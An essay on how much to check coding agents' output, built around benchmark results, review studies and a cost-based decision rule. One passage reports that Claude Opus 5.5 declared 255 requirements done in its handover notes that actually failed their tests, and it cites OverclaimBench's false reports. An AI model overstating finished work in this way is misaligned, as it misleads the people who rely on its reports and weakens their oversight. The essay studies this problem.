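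Trying the agent first wasted money in 2025 but saves almost a third of the cost in 2026. It breaks even when the agent succeeds about 12% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the client notices every failure, which is easier with a logo or a short video than with a database.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks without human help. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautions that part of the rise could come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over. If they have learned which tasks agents do well, the rate would go up even with the same model.

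The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A user who decided how much to check from the average success rate would check the monitoring too much and the code too little.

OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. Asked hypothetically in a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep them. As experts, the researchers can often tell quickly whether an attempt has failed, like the client who can judge the logo.

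### Most tests passed, few assignments finished

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work closer to an ordinary job, with 101 assignments in 101 real software projects. The agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours to question colleagues, resolve contradictions, write the code and hand it over. A typical assignment spreads its requirements over six colleagues, and the model solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code.

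GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for the new behaviour, but it passed every test in only 8 of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of the tests for the new behaviour and every test in 7 assignments. The next best model, Seed Evolving, passed 39.1% and every test in one assignment.

Part of this gap is arithmetic. If an assignment had five or six independent parts and the agent got each one right 63% of the time, it would complete about 8% of assignments:

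0.629^5.5 ≈ 0.08

Missing information seems an obvious cause of the failures, so the researchers gave two models all the requirements in advance. GPT-6 Astra's test score rose to nearly 79%. If the parts were independent, it should then have completed more than a quarter of the assignments:

0.79^5.5 ≈ 0.27

The agent completed exactly as many assignments as before. Most assignments therefore seem to contain at least one part that the agent gets wrong even when it has been shown the requirement. Opus 5.5's runs fit this explanation. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved a requirement that the agent knew about but had implemented wrongly or incompletely.

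Opus 5.5 also lost information when working with colleagues. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. It reported 826 requirements as done in its handover notes, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. Unlike most of the false reports in OverclaimBench, these may be honest mistakes about the code, but they still mislead the person who receives the note.

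A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulated the colleagues in this company, and real colleagues might volunteer more information or lose patience sooner. But a second benchmark, *Take It From Here* (2026), also supports this conclusion. Six combinations of model and harness took over existing projects, with the full history of earlier conversations. They delivered everything requested in 4.95% of cases, and in 8.11% when the benchmark supplied the correct requirements.

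With correct requirements, 96.4% of the programs built without errors and 91.0% passed the tests of earlier behaviour, but only 9.0% passed the tests of the new behaviour. At most 12.6% failed to build or broke earlier behaviour, while 91.9% were incomplete or wrong. A user who checked only whether the program built and the old tests passed would therefore have caught at most 14% of the faulty programs (12.6/91.9).

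The gap between partial and complete success also appears outside simulated companies. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents scored 78.1% on average in Stripe's tests of payment integrations, but passed every required check in only 29.4% of runs. A programmer who plans to finish the work can use a partly correct program, but for someone who plans to take payments with it unchanged, p is 0.294.

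### What human reviewers do

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes) by agents in popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and about 23% were reviewed only by other agents. Humans took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

These figures mostly reflect which projects use agents, so they are weak evidence that people accept agents' work without checking it. Duma and colleagues also compared pull requests within the same projects, and found that humans took part in 30.1% of those by agents and 30.8% of those by people. Both percentages are probably too low, because a maintainer may read a change and accept it without commenting.

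Among the pull requests that received a review, humans alone reviewed 25% of those by people but only 8% of those by agents. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests told an agent to do something, such as fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. These figures don't measure how many errors reviewers caught, and a comment such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) counted as a human review.

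Reviewing agents' code may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they start with less trust in a pull request written by AI, but they described much the same checks for AI and human pull requests. Under the decision rule, lower trust should lead to more checking. These answers are self-reports, so they may not match what the practitioners do in practice.

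*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a study in which 83.8% of pull requests generated with Claude Code were eventually merged. That is much higher than the completion rates in SWE-CoWork, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the programmers who submitted the pull requests chose the tasks and may have discarded or repaired bad attempts first. Maintainers also sometimes merge wrong code.

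People may be worst at checking answers to hard problems, where checking is most needed. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months and gave them four maths problems of increasing difficulty. In the last round, 73.9% said they used AI for difficult problems. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, participants' belief that their answers were right exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points, though they were less confident that they could prove the answers right.

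The study is weak evidence about software because it had only 21 to 36 participants per round, no control group and no programming tasks. But if the pattern holds for software, it would be harmful, because the agent is more likely to be wrong on a hard task and the user's own check would catch a smaller share of the errors.

### Whether delegation saves time

Delegating a program saves no time if checking it takes longer than writing it would have. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) divides the cost of making one's own software into writing it, verifying it, switching to it, running and maintaining it, and the expected cost of its failures. Agents reduce the cost of writing, but Malo and colleagues call it an empirical question whether they also reduce the other costs.

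In the best-known controlled experiment, a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers worked on projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and banned on others. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Companies have since replaced those tools several times, so the trial doesn't show how fast people work with current agents. The mistaken belief is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

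Other studies that Malo and colleagues review find gains that shrink before they reach customers. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased the number of saved code changes more than the number of finished releases. More new applications appeared on software marketplaces, but people's total use of applications didn't rise to match. A study by He and colleagues found an early gain in speed along with a lasting increase in code complexity, which makes later changes harder.

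In a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses from organisations, 32% said they had decided against at least one software purchase because they could build what they needed with agents. The survey did not establish whether the tools built in-house were reliable.

### The dispute over unattended development

Programmers disagree about how long an agent should work unsupervised. Dex Horthy, whose company HumanLayer sells tools for working with coding agents, thinks that unattended agents gradually ruin a project. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*, Horthy describes how HumanLayer let agents develop a product for three or four months with little supervision. The agents wrote 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, including four processes that communicated in several different ways, and the company abandoned all of it. Horthy thinks this happened because agents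 imitate the code they find, so one bad decision leads to more like it.

HumanLayer deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover, so careful supervision might have saved the project with modest extra effort. Horthy also ran part of SlopCodeBench and warned that the sample was small. The best two models each passed 10 of 30 checkpoints.

Jason Gorman, who trains programmers, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy* (2026) that people who report long successful runs have usually failed to notice that the program is broken, and that testing with inserted faults tends to reveal this. This is a serious objection to success stories, since the people who check least will report the fewest failures. Gorman also says that nobody has achieved reliable long-horizon autonomy and that this kind of technology probably never will. That claim is too strong,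 because GPT-6 Astra wrote the Djinnlang translator over several days and a proof checker confirmed that the result met its specification.

Optimists can point to how quickly agents are improving. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Malo and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks at which leading agents succeed half the time has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that they formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

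Reliability over long chains is improving too. The rate of first mistakes in BOBA-Bench halved between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5. It would have to halve between three and four more times before an agent could finish 95% of 20-request chains without a mistake, which the data don't rule out. OpenAI has as much reason as anyone to be optimistic, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes it as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

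The optimists and sceptics disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, because their evidence concerns different terms in the decision rule. The optimists' evidence shows that p is rising, which makes checking less worthwhile. At p = 0.997, the $400 check is worth only $24. The sceptics' best evidence concerns L and d. It shows that damage accumulates in long projects and that cheap checks miss most of it.

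But a user has to know that p is 0.997 before relying on it. By the same 3/n bound as in random testing, establishing a failure rate below 0.3% takes about 1,000 representative tasks, all thoroughly checked and found correct. A company that migrates thousands of similar files can collect such a record, but nobody has one for designing new programming languages.

The optimists' most impressive examples are also easy to check. A migrated program can be compared with its older version, and Lean can check a formal proof. These examples are good evidence that agents can work unattended for days when they can reliably check their work. The sceptics currently have the better case for work without such a check, and a faster or cheaper model does not by itself weaken that case.

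### Prototypes, translations and new designs

The rule gives very different advice for different jobs. The figures in this table are invented, except that 23% is the share of wrong code that Opus 5.5 caught as a reviewer in BOBA-Bench:

| Job and check | p | d | L | Most the check is worth | Expected loss after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype for one demonstration, tried out by hand | 0.5 | 0.8 | $200 | $80 | $20 |
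| Old COBOL program in a new language, compared with the original | 0.8 | 0.9 | $100,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 |
| Compiler for a new language, reviewed by a model | 0.5 | 0.23 | $100,000 | $11,500 | $38,500 |

**A prototype** needs little checking, because the worst outcome is an embarrassing demonstration. Its owner can let an agent run for hours and check the result just by trying it. The prototype becomes dangerous when people like it and start using it for real work, because L may then rise a hundredfold overnight while the code stays the same. cuzzo lost much of the time spent on CLEAR by keeping a messy first version. It is safer to keep the prototype as an example of what the program should do and have the agent write the real program from scratch, with proper tests.

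**A translation with a reference**, where the old program's output can be used to check the new program, suits long unattended runs best. The owner should spend money on test inputs rather than on people to read the code. For example, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 transactions comes out differently, a bank needs about 30,000 representative transactions on which the two programs all agree. It should keep these transactions from the agent until the end and use new ones after each repair. Someone who knows the business also has to add cases that ordinary transactions may not include, such as a leap day or a closed account.

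When the comparison fails, the harness can pass the failing case back to the agent. In BOBA-Bench, even a message saying only that something was wrong raised the share of completed chains, and a failing case is much more informative. A person needs to step in mainly when the old program's behaviour looks wrong, because only the business can decide whether to keep that behaviour.

**A new design** has no reference to check against, so the table still shows an expected loss of $38,500 after the model's review. Repeating the same review would do little to reduce that loss. Most of the human effort should come before the agent writes much code. The designers of a new language, for example, can write down which errors the type checker must rule out and work out by hand what a few dozen awkward programs should do. A model can help by looking for programs that break the rules.

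The agent should then build the parts in order of how much depends on them, and stop for a check after each one. A slow, simple interpreter is a good first part because it can serve as a reference for the compiler. A formal proof may be worth the effort for a small core such as the typing rules. If no available check lowers the expected loss enough, the owner should delegate a smaller piece, or limit L by keeping the language out of important programs until it has been in use for some time.

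Specialists in the subject remain useful even when they don't write the code. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised an agent working on a scientific program called CLAX-PT. The program passed its numerical tests, but the physicist recognised that one of its calculations made no physical sense.
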